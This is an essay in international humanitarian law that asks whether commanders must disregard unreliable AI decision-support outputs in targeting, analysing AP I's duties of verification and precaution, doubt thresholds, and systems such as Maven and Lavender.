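# The duty of a commander to disregard unreliable AI system outputs under international humanitarian law

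## AI decision-support systems and the law a commander must follow in an attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of armed conflict, limits how the parties to a war may fight it. The main written rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I (AP I), a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Those rules require the people who plan and order an attack to check what they are about to hit, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

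Armed forces now use AI to help with part of that checking. An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) is software that uses AI to analyse data and advise a human, who makes the decision. In targeting, the advice can be as specific as a ranked list of buildings to bomb. Some of that advice is wrong, and a system may be wrong often enough that a careful officer should stop relying on it. AP I has no article on that situation. Any duty of a commander to disregard an unreliable system must therefore come from the general rules on attacks, which states negotiated in the 1970s, long before this kind of software existed.

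### What the software does

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision-support software to the 1970s, when programmers built it from intricate decision trees. Such a system follows rules written by people, and the same input always gives the same output. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. If the answer is wrong, a person can go through the formula and find out why.

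In machine learning, developers train a model on a large quantity of data, a process that adjusts the model's internal parameters until it picks out useful patterns. Nobody writes down the rules the model follows, and often nobody can work them out from the finished model either. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe such models as "black boxes" because people struggle to trace how an input leads to an output. An officer who wonders why the software flagged one house and not the house next door may get no usable answer.

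"AI-DSS" covers several different tools, and Wood and colleagues complain that people argue about "AI" in general when a criticism of one tool may not apply to another. Image-recognition models search live sensor feeds for tanks, aircraft or soldiers. Signal-analysis models process radar returns, seismic readings, phone calls, radio broadcasts and emails. Data-fusion platforms combine many such streams. MetaConstellation, a product of the US company Palantir, brings together data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and ship-tracking signals, and Palantir claims that users can set their own alerts and ask it questions in plain English. Vendors also advertise large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, for writing briefings and reports.

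These tools also fail in different ways. An image model may mistake a water tanker for a missile launcher. A language model may produce a fluent summary of an intelligence file that omits the only line about children living in the house, or includes a line with no basis in the file.

Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, sort the outputs of decision-support systems by function. Software can describe (filter and flag information), predict (forecast where enemy troops will move) or prescribe (propose a course of action or nominate a target), and one system may do all three. In their example of a target nomination, the software marks a person as a possible target because data on that person's daily habits correlate with those of people the military already suspects, although nobody has seen the person do anything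 hostile.

In principle, an autonomous weapon differs from an AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) because, once activated, it identifies and selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. If it mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks the civilian unless something stops it. An AI-DSS that makes the same mistake leads to harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that reducing the risk from an AI-DSS depends on whether users can "challenge, correct or disregard inaccurate outputs".

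In practice, the line between supporting a decision and making it blurs. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the US Patriot missile system, which has a manual mode in which an operator decides whether to engage and an "auto-fire" mode in which the system engages by itself. Even where a person always decides, that person may do little more than approve the machine's output because of automation bias, the tendency to accept such output without checking it enough. Dorsey and Bo (2025) make this point most forcefully in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*. Drawing on the reported Israeli use of such systems since October 2023, they argue that software has moved into the core work of identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and that it can displace meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. They may well be right, but the evidence is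 limited. Nadibaidze and colleagues acknowledge about their own case studies that it is difficult to determine, without privileged access, what part an AI-DSS played in any particular use of force.

### Where outputs enter the targeting cycle

US and NATO forces organise planned attacks in a joint targeting cycle of six phases ("joint" because several services take part). Blanchard and Bruun condense it to four, but their account of where AI is used also fits the full version easily. Suppose a commander wants to stop an enemy from resupplying its rocket units.

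1. The commander sets objectives and gives guidance. Blanchard and Bruun think AI support at this level is still more an aspiration than a reality, although wargaming software may have some indirect influence.
2. Analysts develop and prioritise targets. They look for people and objects whose loss would serve the objective, research them, vet them and put them on a list. AI outputs enter here in quantity: an image model picks out a warehouse, a fusion platform links it to truck movements and phone traffic, and a ranking tool moves it up the list.
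3. Planners analyse capabilities. They match weapons to targets and estimate the effects, including the harm to civilians nearby. Software can suggest a munition or contribute to the estimate of civilian harm.
4. The commander decides which targets to strike and assigns forces. The commander may see a target file with a machine-written summary on top, plus a recommendation about which unit is best placed to attack.
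5. The assigned unit plans the mission and carries it out. Tracking tools keep the target's position up to date. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses mobile-phone location data to alert operators when a chosen person reaches a given place. Forces also handle targets that appear at short notice within this phase, sometimes in minutes.
6. Analysts assess the result. AI can help them to judge the damage, and their findings feed the next round of target lists.

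In real operations, the phases overlap, run backwards and sometimes happen all at once, but listing them in order shows how errors carry over from one phase to the next. If an image model mislabels the warehouse in phase 2, the commander in phase 4 sees only an entry on a vetted list. Unless someone has recorded where the entry came from, it looks much like one based on three human sources and a week of surveillance.

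### A system in use: Maven

The best-documented current example is the US military's Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to use software to detect, tag and track objects or people in the huge volume of footage from drones, aircraft and satellites. Palantir supplies the current platform. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), it also combines many data sources on shared maps, tracks targets and recommends available weapons, and it can cut the time between detection and strike from hours to minutes or less.

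In March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated how a user plans a strike with the software. The user clicks on an object on the map to turn it into a "detection", which moves into a workflow. The software then proposes courses of action and suitable assets for the strike, and the user picks one and sends it forward, "all from one system". Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven incorporated Claude, Anthropic's language model, in late 2024. With the combined system, commanders could generate target lists by category (radar stations, missile batteries, senior commanders), rank them by strategic importance, and get new lists within minutes of a damage report. By May 2026, he adds, the Pentagon had barred Anthropic from military work and recruited other companies, including OpenAI, to take over its role.

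Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that Stanley credits Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. That is roughly 340 targets a day, or one about every four minutes. The figure does not show how many proposals were wrong or how long anyone looked at each target, since many teams work in parallel and analysts may have built some files years earlier. The White House claimed that every target was a legitimate military one. Klare counters with press reports of destroyed civilian facilities, including a primary school in Minab, though AI's role there remains unclear.

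Maven is also becoming a permanent part of US military operations. By March 2026, it was running in every US combatant command, the regional and functional headquarters that direct operations (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026). The number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that from 1 October the Marine Corps told organisations at every level to give authorised personnel their own accounts.

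On 9 March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of September, which would give it a dedicated line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year plan. Feinberg wrote that the status would also "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards", the part of the memo most relevant to reliability. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026), a former senior defence official said that forces might also start to use the platform to run their targeting, whereas previously it had generated targets that humans then reviewed.

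In *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, published in late November, Vincent (2026) still described Maven's move to program-of-record status as something that leaders had directed, and did not report its completion. The office in charge of Maven had been renamed the Super Intelligence Office after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "super intelligence" in official documents, though the order changed no existing AI regulations. Pentagon spokespersons declined to confirm who was running the Maven program. These details matter because a commander who wants to know how often the system is wrong depends on the people who manage and test it.

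### The basic rules on attacks

An attack must comply with the rules in Articles 48, 51, 52 and 57 of Additional Protocol I, regardless of the software's output.

The law starts with the principle of distinction. Article 48 requires the parties to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians, who lose that protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Both conditions must be met. A factory that makes artillery shells normally meets them, but a bakery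 whose owner merely supports the army does not.

The proportionality rule applies once the target is lawful. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A lone sniper on the roof of an apartment block is a lawful target, but a commander who flattens the block with dozens of families inside to kill the sniper breaks the rule. The commander must compare harm and advantage as forecast before the attack. If software estimates that five people are in the building when there are fifty, the commander may weigh the two conscientiously and still get it badly wrong.

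Precautions are practical steps that help a commander follow the other two rules. Article 57(2) lists several. Under the duty to verify, those responsible must do everything feasible to check that they may lawfully attack the target. They must also choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive, and give effective warning where circumstances permit. In the warehouse example, the staff send a drone to watch the building before the strike, learn that civilian packers work there until six, and move the attack to midnight. Lawyers call such steps "active" precautions, according to *Principle of precautions* by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. "Passive" precautions are steps that a party takes to protect civilians under its own control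 from enemy attacks.

The broadest of these obligations is in Article 57(1), which requires forces to take constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects "in the conduct of military operations", a wider phrase than "attacks". An officer who sends a tank column around a crowded market when a clear road is available is taking constant care, even though no attack is under way. This breadth matters for software because staff choose it, load it with data and configure it well before any attack.

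### Who has to comply, and how much they have to do

The duty to verify falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Article 57 sets no minimum rank, and some governments feared this would put heavy legal burdens on junior officers. When Switzerland ratified AP I in 1982, it accepted these duties only for officers at battalion level and above; it withdrew the reservation in 2005. On the ordinary reading, a lieutenant who calls in artillery decides upon an attack, and a staff officer who assembles the target list helps to plan one. The duty to cancel is not limited to those who plan or decide, so it also applies to the crew that carries out the strike. Software bears none of these duties. "Commander" is shorthand for the responsible human, but in a large headquarters that may be several people, each with only part of the information.

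These rules depend heavily on the word "feasible", which AP I does not define. A 1996 treaty on landmines (Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons) defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible", taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Several states, including the United Kingdom, adopted much the same wording when they ratified AP I.

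A commander does not have to do everything physically possible to verify a target. A platoon under fire with thirty seconds to respond cannot wait for a second satellite pass, but a headquarters that has watched a stationary warehouse for two days, with a drone still overhead, can easily take another look. What is feasible also depends on an army's means. A force with more sensors and analysts can do more checking, and the law requires more of it. The effect of fast software is less clear. It may free hours of analysts' time for verification, or the headquarters may use those hours to strike more targets.

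Lawyers usually judge whether a commander did enough by asking what a reasonable commander would have done in the same position with the same information. AP I does not contain the phrase "reasonable commander", but the idea appears throughout the case law. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tested proportionality from the standpoint of a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances who makes reasonable use of the available information.

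The test protects commanders from being judged in hindsight. After the Second World War, a US military tribunal acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway because he had honestly, and with some reason, expected a Soviet advance that never came. But the words "reasonable use" mean that good faith alone is not enough. A commander who leaves a warning unread cannot rely on ignorance of its contents. There is no evident reason to treat a warning about targeting software differently from one about an unreliable informant.

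### States that never joined the treaty

AP I had 175 parties as of June 2025, according to Wikiwand's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed. These non-parties include the states whose AI-assisted campaigns have drawn the most attention. For them, the question is what customary international law requires. Customary rules arise from a general practice that states follow because they consider it legally required.

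Yves Sandoz, a long-serving legal director of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), helped to edit its commentary on the treaty. He writes in *Commentary* that one cannot simply say that the 1977 Protocols are, or are not, part of customary law. Each rule has to be assessed separately.

The case that the core rules are customary law is strong. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law includes distinction, proportionality and precautions, and Diakonia, a Swedish organisation with a legal centre on IHL, cites the study's Rule 15 as the customary rule on precautions. Rule 16 repeats the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. The US government criticised the study's methods in 2006 but did not dispute the basic principles. Michael Matheson, a State Department lawyer, had said in 1987 that the United States supported protecting civilians from direct attack and taking all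 practicable precautions, and the Pentagon's Law of War Manual treats distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions as binding on US forces. The United States is also a party to the 1996 landmines treaty, so it has formally accepted the treaty's definition of "feasible", at least for mines.

Agreement is weaker on some points. US military lawyers have treated "constant care" as AP I wording that can be read in several ways, and the United States has long had its own view of how much doubt should stop an attack. Neither point excuses an American commander from verification, but an argument based on customary law is safer if it relies on feasible precautions rather than constant care.

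These rules all concern what a commander believes about a target, as do AP I's rules on doubt. Article 50 treats a person whose status is in doubt as a civilian, and Article 52 contains a similar presumption for places such as homes, schools and houses of worship. Suppose an image model labels a building as a weapons store with 94% confidence. The officer who receives the label has no particular reason to think the building is a home, but has just learned that the developers trained the model on images from another country, where buildings look different. The officer now has reason to doubt the model but has learned nothing new about the building. What, if anything, does the law require the officer to do about that doubt?

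## Where the duty comes from and how much doubt triggers it

The officer may not order a strike based on that label alone. This follows from several provisions of AP I, which cover software as written.

### From checking a target to distrusting a source

The argument for a duty to disregard unreliable outputs starts with the duty to verify in Article 57(2)(a)(i). To verify something, a commander needs positive grounds for believing it. A commander can't conclude that a building holds weapons just because there is no evidence that it is a home. The grounds have to come from information, some of which is unreliable.

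According to paragraph 2195 of the ICRC's commentary on AP I, commanders who attack from a distance seldom see the target themselves and have to rely on information from intelligence and reconnaissance units. They remain responsible all the same, and must call for more information if they have even a slight doubt. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, likewise holds that a commander may attack only once convinced, on all the information at hand, that the target is military. He adds that this is a duty of effort, so a commander who checked properly and was still wrong has not breached it. According to paragraph 2198 of the commentary, on what is feasible, the attacker should take the necessary steps in good time.

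In 1999 the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) asked a committee to review NATO's bombing campaign of that year. The committee's *Final Report to the Prosecutor* is advice on whether to open an investigation, not a judgment, but later writers on AI targeting rely on its paragraph 29, which calls the duty to verify "high but not absolute". A commander must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate target information, and must direct forces to use available technical means to identify targets. Because the duty includes evaluation, a headquarters that gathers outputs without assessing their reliability meets only part of it.

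Under the same paragraph, commanders also have some discretion over which resources to use, and a few failures do not prove precautions inadequate if they have worked in a very high percentage of cases. A force that uses AI could make the same argument, but only if someone has counted how often its precautions failed.

If doubt remains after the checks are exhausted, the presumptions of civilian status in Articles 50(1) and 52(3) apply. Article 52(3) leaves out objects with no normal civilian purpose, but Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, think it self-evident that doubt can rule out attacks on those as well. The officer therefore has an express presumption to apply if the suspected weapons store looks like a house, and reaches much the same result through the duty to verify if it is an unmarked concrete shed.

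After the decision to attack, Article 57(2)(b) requires forces to cancel or suspend the attack if it "becomes apparent" that the objective is not a military one. Doubt about an AI system will seldom meet that standard by itself, because learning that a model misreads foreign rooftops does not make it apparent that a particular building is civilian. The duty to verify covers many of these cases. Quéguiner notes that if time passes between planning and attack, the attacker must update the information. A commander who learns on Tuesday that a faulty model produced Monday's target list still has to decide whether to go ahead, and can no longer rely on Monday's check.

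A commander may therefore give an output only as much weight as the reasons for trusting it justify. If there is no reason to trust it, the commander must disregard it and decide on the remaining evidence. AP I does not require the commander to switch the software off or to assume that everything it produces is false.

This reasoning is older than AI targeting. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US forces tried to locate Iraqi leaders by intercepting satellite phones. Quéguiner, drawing on a Human Rights Watch investigation, notes that a phone's location may not be its owner's, since the owner may have changed phones. He thinks the technique, backed by voice matching or informants, could have satisfied the duty to verify if it had been reliable, but that it apparently was not. His argument relies on this general duty, without a special rule for phone tracking. He also holds that bombing on mere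 suspicion that a target is military breaches the principle of distinction itself.

### How far back the duty to verify reaches

A commander usually sees an output after other people have made the choices that determine how good it is. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, separates those choices into stages and argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage. He illustrates the stages with Lavender, a system that, according to an April 2024 report in *+972 Magazine*, gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Israel disputes the report, and Wolf does not assume that it is accurate.

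1. **Legal qualification.** Someone decides who or what may lawfully be attacked, either one by one or as a class, such as "operatives of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad". Wolf sees few signs that states plan to use AI for this.
2. **Choice of method.** Someone decides how to sort people into the class. Soldiers could do it face to face, analysts could do it from files, or software could propose names for a person to confirm.
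3. **Choice of features.** Someone decides which signs count. A sign can be the very fact that makes a person a target, such as carrying munitions for an armed group. Often it is a proxy, something that merely tends to go along with that fact. A uniform is a good proxy in a conventional war. The proxies in reports about Israel were weaker: belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or frequently changing phones or addresses.
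4. **Classification.** The software applies the features to a particular person, and a human accepts or rejects the result. With Lavender, the human reportedly checked only that the person was male.
5. **Identification and location.** Someone has to find the person and establish that the individual at that spot is the one on the list, perhaps by face recognition or a mobile phone. The choices of method and features come up again here.

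Wolf observes that forces in ordinary combat normally need either classification or identification, but not both. For example, a soldier who sees an enemy uniform does not need to know the wearer's name. A system like Lavender classifies people whose location is unknown, so a second process must find them. Even when the classification is correct, that second process can lead to the death of a stranger who bought the suspect's old phone.

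Legal writers mostly illustrate the duty to verify with questions of legal classification, such as whether a given bridge is a military objective. Wolf argues that the duty covers every stage at which a precaution could make mistaken attacks on civilians less likely, since that is the rule's purpose. He cites NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which planners had confused with a different building. Commentators treat that mistake as a matter for the duty to verify. Wolf also imagines a factory that lawyers have carefully found to be a lawful target. To protect its pilots, the air force bombs from so high that the crews cannot distinguish the factory from similar civilian ones nearby. If the duty ended with the lawyers' finding, the crews could lawfully bomb a civilian factory through careless identification.

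The argument is very strong for identification, which the ICTY committee mentions expressly. It is less secure for the choice of method and features. A sceptic could say that a data scientist who picks features in peacetime is not planning or deciding upon an attack, and that there is no objective to verify yet. An ICRC (2019) blog post on urban warfare partly answers this objection by arguing that the duties in Article 57 have no time limit, and that commanders must start verifying well before they plan an attack so that they have the information they need when time is short. That still leaves open who must do this early work. It seems safest to say that a commander who later relies on the system must find out, as far as feasible, how those early choices were made. A brigade commander cannot retrain a model but can ask which signs it uses, and can refuse to use a list if nobody knows.

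Wolf considers a precaution feasible when its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantages, which include slower operations, extra analysts and real fighters who escape. States therefore need not take every possible precaution at each stage. He distinguishes this test from the proportionality rule, but it still involves more balancing than the words "practicable or practically possible" suggest, and it gives states considerable discretion. However, if the chosen features flag civilians at an extremely high rate and the human reviewers do not correct this, Wolf thinks the method may amount to an indiscriminate attack, which AP I prohibits regardless of military advantage.

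### Is an AI output just another source?

In *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Natali Gbele goes further and argues that commanders must assess the AI-DSS as well as the target, because software can spread an old error quickly through many files, and people tend to trust it too readily and often cannot see how it reached a result. In her view, putting a human at the end of the process is not enough if an opaque or poorly validated system has filtered everything that person sees.

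The opposing view is that an AI output is one more piece of intelligence and the rules do not change. Wolf quotes Michael Schmitt, a leading scholar of targeting law, who wrote in 2024 that an analyst could do the same task by hand, though usually more slowly and less thoroughly. According to Wolf, the Israeli military responded similarly to the press reports, asking critics to consider the whole targeting process, in which people verify targets just as they would without AI.

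The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Gbele writes that the duty to verify stays the same whatever the technology, although she ends by claiming that AI expands its scope. Before relying on an informant, intelligence officers ask how the informant knows and how often earlier tips turned out to be true. An officer who treated software as "just another source" would have to ask the same questions, and so would still have to ask about its errors.

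The two positions differ on an officer who has good evidence from elsewhere. Suppose the officer watches the weapons store by drone for a day, sees soldiers unload rockets, and has a trusted informant inside, but has never asked how the image model performs. If the model's output is only a source, the officer has complied, because the target has been checked by other means and the output no longer matters. On a strict reading of Gbele's position, the officer would still have failed in the duty. That seems wrong on the text of Article 57, which is about verifying the objective. Knowing more about the model would not make this attack safer for civilians.

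Her argument is much stronger for a headquarters that processes hundreds of nominations. A model that mistakes a common kind of farm building for a missile shelter will repeat the mistake wherever that kind of building appears, whereas a short-sighted informant causes errors in only a few files. A reviewer who opens one file at a time may find nothing odd in any of them, because the model's error shows only when someone compares many files with what was on the ground. Doing the traditional check more carefully cannot reveal it, so in that setting examining the system is part of verifying the targets.

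The difference also affects who is responsible for a bad source. According to Quéguiner, intelligence services are responsible for supplying unreliable information, and commanders are responsible for making bad decisions based on reliable information. Software cannot take on the intelligence service's responsibility. Unless some person has to examine the system, everyone involved can blame someone else. A separate duty to assess the system would close this gap, and a force could breach that duty before attacking anything.

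Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, challenges the factual premise of the Israeli answer, that people verify targets as they always did. As in her work with Bo, she warns that software may displace human judgement, so nobody can assume that human oversight will catch its errors. If she is right, the premise may be false. A headquarters could then be in breach even under the law as Schmitt describes it, for example if its analysts now spend twenty seconds on work that used to take a morning.

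Gbele also suggests a second legal basis, the duty in Article 57(2)(a)(ii) to choose means and methods of attack with care. This fits poorly because that clause is about incidental harm to civilians near a target, and a family that the attacker has mistaken for fighters is the target itself. The duty to verify is the better basis, and it supports a slightly narrower version of her conclusion: a commander must have reason to trust the system whenever its output influences the decision. Instead of testing the system personally, the commander can rely on people who did, if there is good reason to think they tested it properly.

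### How much doubt is too much

Taken literally, the phrase "in case of doubt" would stop nearly every attack, since some doubt almost always remains. Schmitt and Schauss reject that reading as contrary to how states have always fought. The diplomats who negotiated AP I left the level of doubt open. They did not adopt Australia's proposal to presume a person to be a civilian until that person's status was "otherwise established". Nor did they adopt the standard Belgium and the United Kingdom wanted, under which the presumption would last until there were reasonable grounds to suppose the person was about to commit a hostile act.

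Part of the confusion comes from mixing up the doubt that requires another check with the doubt that forbids an attack. The ICRC commentary's "slight doubt" is enough to require another check if one is feasible. The level that forbids the attack is higher, and courts, governments and scholars have described it differently.

Under the trial judgment against General Galić, nobody may attack a person when it is "not reasonable to believe", given the attacker's circumstances and information, that the person is a combatant. The judges were deciding a criminal case, so the prosecution had to show that no reasonable person could have held that belief. A commander could fall short of good verification and still be acquitted on that test. But whether the belief was reasonable still depends on the information available to the commander, including any report they have read on the model's failures.

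Britain worded the rule differently when it ratified AP I in 1998, and its military manual, which Schmitt and Schauss quote, repeats that wording. A person gets the benefit of the doubt only in cases of "substantial doubt", and only after the commander has assessed the information available from all sources. The rule does not override the commander's duty to protect the troops or "preserve the military situation". Schmitt and Schauss comment that these qualifications make the rule's application depend partly on military pressures. France entered a similar reservation. Even the British wording requires the assessment first. A commander who has never considered whether the software works has not assessed its output, and so cannot yet say whether the remaining doubt is substantial.

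The 2016 edition of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual recognised "no legal presumption of civilian status" for persons or objects, as quoted in Defence Connect's *Presumed civilian status added to US Law of War*. The drafters worried that a presumption would increase the danger to civilians, partly because it might encourage defenders to hide among them. The July 2023 revision reversed this position. Commanders must now presume that persons and objects are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives, according to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*. When the US Department of Defense released the revision, it called this a legal duty, announced a new section on verifying targets, and insisted that the law lets commanders act "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments.

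The revision sets an American commander's starting point but does not specify how much information is enough to depart from it. The word "indicates" still sets some limit, because a label from a model that the officer has good reason to distrust does not indicate much about the building.

Rules of engagement, the orders that tell soldiers when they may use force, often use stricter-sounding terms. In Afghanistan and Iraq, US forces needed "positive identification", defined as a reasonable certainty that the proposed target was a legitimate military target. For counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields, a 2013 White House policy required "near certainty". Schmitt and Schauss warn against reading either phrase as the legal minimum, because governments often set stricter rules for policy reasons. An officer who attacks with less certainty than the rules of engagement require disobeys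 an order, but has not necessarily violated IHL.

Expert manuals do not give a more precise test. According to Schmitt and Schauss, the Harvard manual on air and missile warfare sets the threshold at the doubt that would make a reasonable attacker hold back, which is true but circular. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, on cyber operations, treats the presumption for persons as customary law but calls the amount of doubt needed to trigger it "unsettled". Its experts could not agree that any presumption exists for objects.

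Geoffrey Corn, an American military law scholar, borrows a graduated set of standards from US constitutional law on searches. Enemy soldiers and equipment require only "reasonable suspicion", normally civilian objects require "probable cause", and civilians who may be taking part in the fighting require a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not). Away from active hostilities, he would require something close to clear and convincing proof. The low standard for military equipment is awkward where AI is involved, because software has often made that classification. If an image model mistakes a water tanker for a missile launcher, the commander needs only reasonable suspicion instead of probable cause, which makes the mistake harder to catch.

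Adil Haque, a legal philosopher, sets a minimum standard that he calls reasonable belief. The evidence that a person is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that the person is protected, and it must be reliable enough to justify forming any belief at all. Whether more certainty is required depends on what is at stake. An attack on a probable insurgent leader may need to meet only the minimum if the attacker cannot feasibly wait for better information, while an attack on someone who may do minor office work for an armed group may need near certainty.

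Schmitt and Schauss decline to name a fixed threshold, arguing that in practice the certainty a commander needs depends on the whole situation. The ICRC's 2009 guidance on civilians who take part in hostilities similarly lists as factors the intelligence available, the urgency, and the harm that a wrong decision would cause to the attacking force or to civilians.

A fixed threshold helps only if the number compared with it means what it appears to mean, and checking that takes statistical testing. Many systems print a confidence figure, so a threshold would be easy to apply. Under a 90% rule, the officer holding the 94% label would have an instant answer, but it could easily be wrong because the figure comes from the model in doubt. Haque's requirement that evidence be reliable enough to support a belief addresses this problem directly. A score of 94% from a model that nobody has tested on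 local buildings does not justify a belief that the building is 94% likely to be a weapons store, and it may not justify any belief about the building.

The choice of standard hardly matters for this officer, because all of them, including the US manual's, rule out attacks based on mere speculation, and an untested label with no supporting evidence is little more than that. The choice matters when the evidence is stronger but still inconclusive. Suppose the officer also has blurred drone footage of trucks arriving at night, and rockets from that neighbourhood are landing on the officer's own troops. The British wording may allow an attack, because the danger to the troops is a relevant factor. Rules of engagement that require reasonable certainty may not, unless they make a separate exception for self-defence.

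### When doubt about the system becomes doubt about the target

An output is evidence only to the extent that the system is more likely to flag a real weapons store than another building. If it is equally likely to flag either, the officer knows no more about the building than before the software ran. So when the output is the only evidence, doubt about the system is also doubt about whether the building is a military objective. The officer must look for more information if that is feasible. If none is available, the officer cannot treat the building as a military objective.

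When there is other evidence, the officer can set the output aside and ask whether the rest of the file would justify the attack on its own. It would if a drone crew had watched soldiers carry rockets into the building. The attack may then be lawful even if the model turns out to be worthless, although proportionality and the other precautions still apply. The officer can therefore disregard an unreliable output without having to spare every target in it.

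However, the rest of the file must be separate evidence. Three reports that all draw on one old database amount to one report, and an analyst who studies an image with a red box already drawn round the "weapons store" is not giving an independent opinion. Wolf distinguishes two ways a human reviewer can check a result. The reviewer can go over the data the software used and ask whether the result looks right, which Wolf compares to a gut feeling, or apply a feature the software has not used. The second is more likely to add something new, but even a new feature can be nearly useless. The reported Lavender check, that the person was male, would have caught women flagged by mistake but not men flagged by mistake, and roughly half of any population is male.

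Corroborating evidence has to be independent and capable of distinguishing a target from a civilian. Footage of trucks arriving at night is consistent with a weapons store, but also with a bakery. It may look persuasive in a file headed "probable weapons store", and an officer can guard against that by asking what the footage would suggest without the heading.

A partly reliable system falls between these cases, and the officer need not judge it as a whole. If testing has shown that a model recognises tanks well in open desert but badly in towns, the officer may rely on it in the desert but must discount it in towns. Several weak pieces of evidence, such as a doubtful output, a doubtful informant and an ambiguous photograph, may also together justify a belief that none of them could justify alone, provided that they do not share the same flaw. If the data that the software processed included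 the informant's tip, for example, the officer would be counting the tip twice.

### When the output is "civilian"

Wolf's article concentrates on civilians whom software wrongly flags as targets. Software also wrongly flags targets as civilians, and AP I has no express rule on whether a commander may disregard a "civilian" output as freely as a "target" output. The answer has to come from the same provisions, which apply differently to the two kinds of output.

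Article 57 requires grounds for attacking but not for holding fire. If the officer disregards an unreliable output and has no other information, the officer may not attack, whether the output was "target" or "civilian". Disregarding a "civilian" output removes a reason to think that the building is civilian, but it does not supply a reason to think that it is military.

The decision is harder when other evidence supports an attack. Suppose intercepted radio traffic places a rocket crew in a parked lorry, but an image model labels the lorry as an aid vehicle. If tests have shown that the model calls almost every lorry an aid vehicle, the officer can set the label aside. If nobody has tested the model, the label may still be right, and that possibility is enough to raise the slight doubt that calls for another look. With a drone overhead and no hurry, the officer has to take that look. If the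 crew is about to fire, there may be no time, and the radio evidence may be strong enough on its own. An untested "target" label, however, cannot help to justify an attack, because the commander needs positive grounds.

The officer may still conclude that other evidence outweighs the system's output, but must compare them first. If the output alone were decisive, a fault that made a system label everything "civilian" would protect an entire enemy army. Wolf counts missed lawful targets as a real military disadvantage, which states may weigh when they decide what is feasible. The British wording requires substantial doubt after an assessment of every source.

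Knowing which kind of mistake a system tends to make also helps a commander decide which outputs to disregard. If its operators have set it to flag anyone with the slightest resemblance to a fighter, many of its "target" outputs will be wrong, but a person it still classes as a civilian probably is one. A commander who has heard only that the system is "unreliable" might discard those civilian classifications too, even though they deserve trust. The absence of any flag, however, does not show that no one is present, because a model built to find tanks may return nothing when it scans a street full of families.

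A commander who follows the software whenever it proposes a target but calls it unreliable whenever it indicates civilians will find it hard to claim good faith. The same applies to estimates of how many people are inside a building, which feed into the proportionality assessment. If the tool is unreliable, the commander cannot rely on an estimate of zero and has to judge the number another way. An estimate of thirty from the same tool may be just as wrong, but it gives a commander who had assumed the building was empty a reason to check before the strike.

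## Working out how often a system's output is wrong

To decide how far to trust an output, an officer needs to know how often outputs of that kind are wrong. Testers can measure this, but the result depends heavily on what they count, and people often quote figures for targeting software without saying what was counted.

### From weak signs to a score

Software that sorts people into fighters and civilians relies mostly on proxies, such as frequent changes of phone. Wolf explains how a system can get useful results by combining proxies that are almost useless individually. His illustration uses ten signs, each slightly more common among fighters than among civilians. A person who shows one sign is barely more suspect than a person who shows none, but of the people who show all ten, perhaps 90% are fighters. The probability drops to 80% or 75% for people with nine signs, depending on which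 one is missing, and to about 70% for people with eight. Other features lower the probability. If the armed group has no women in its ranks, a woman who shows nine signs may have only a 0.1% chance of being a fighter.

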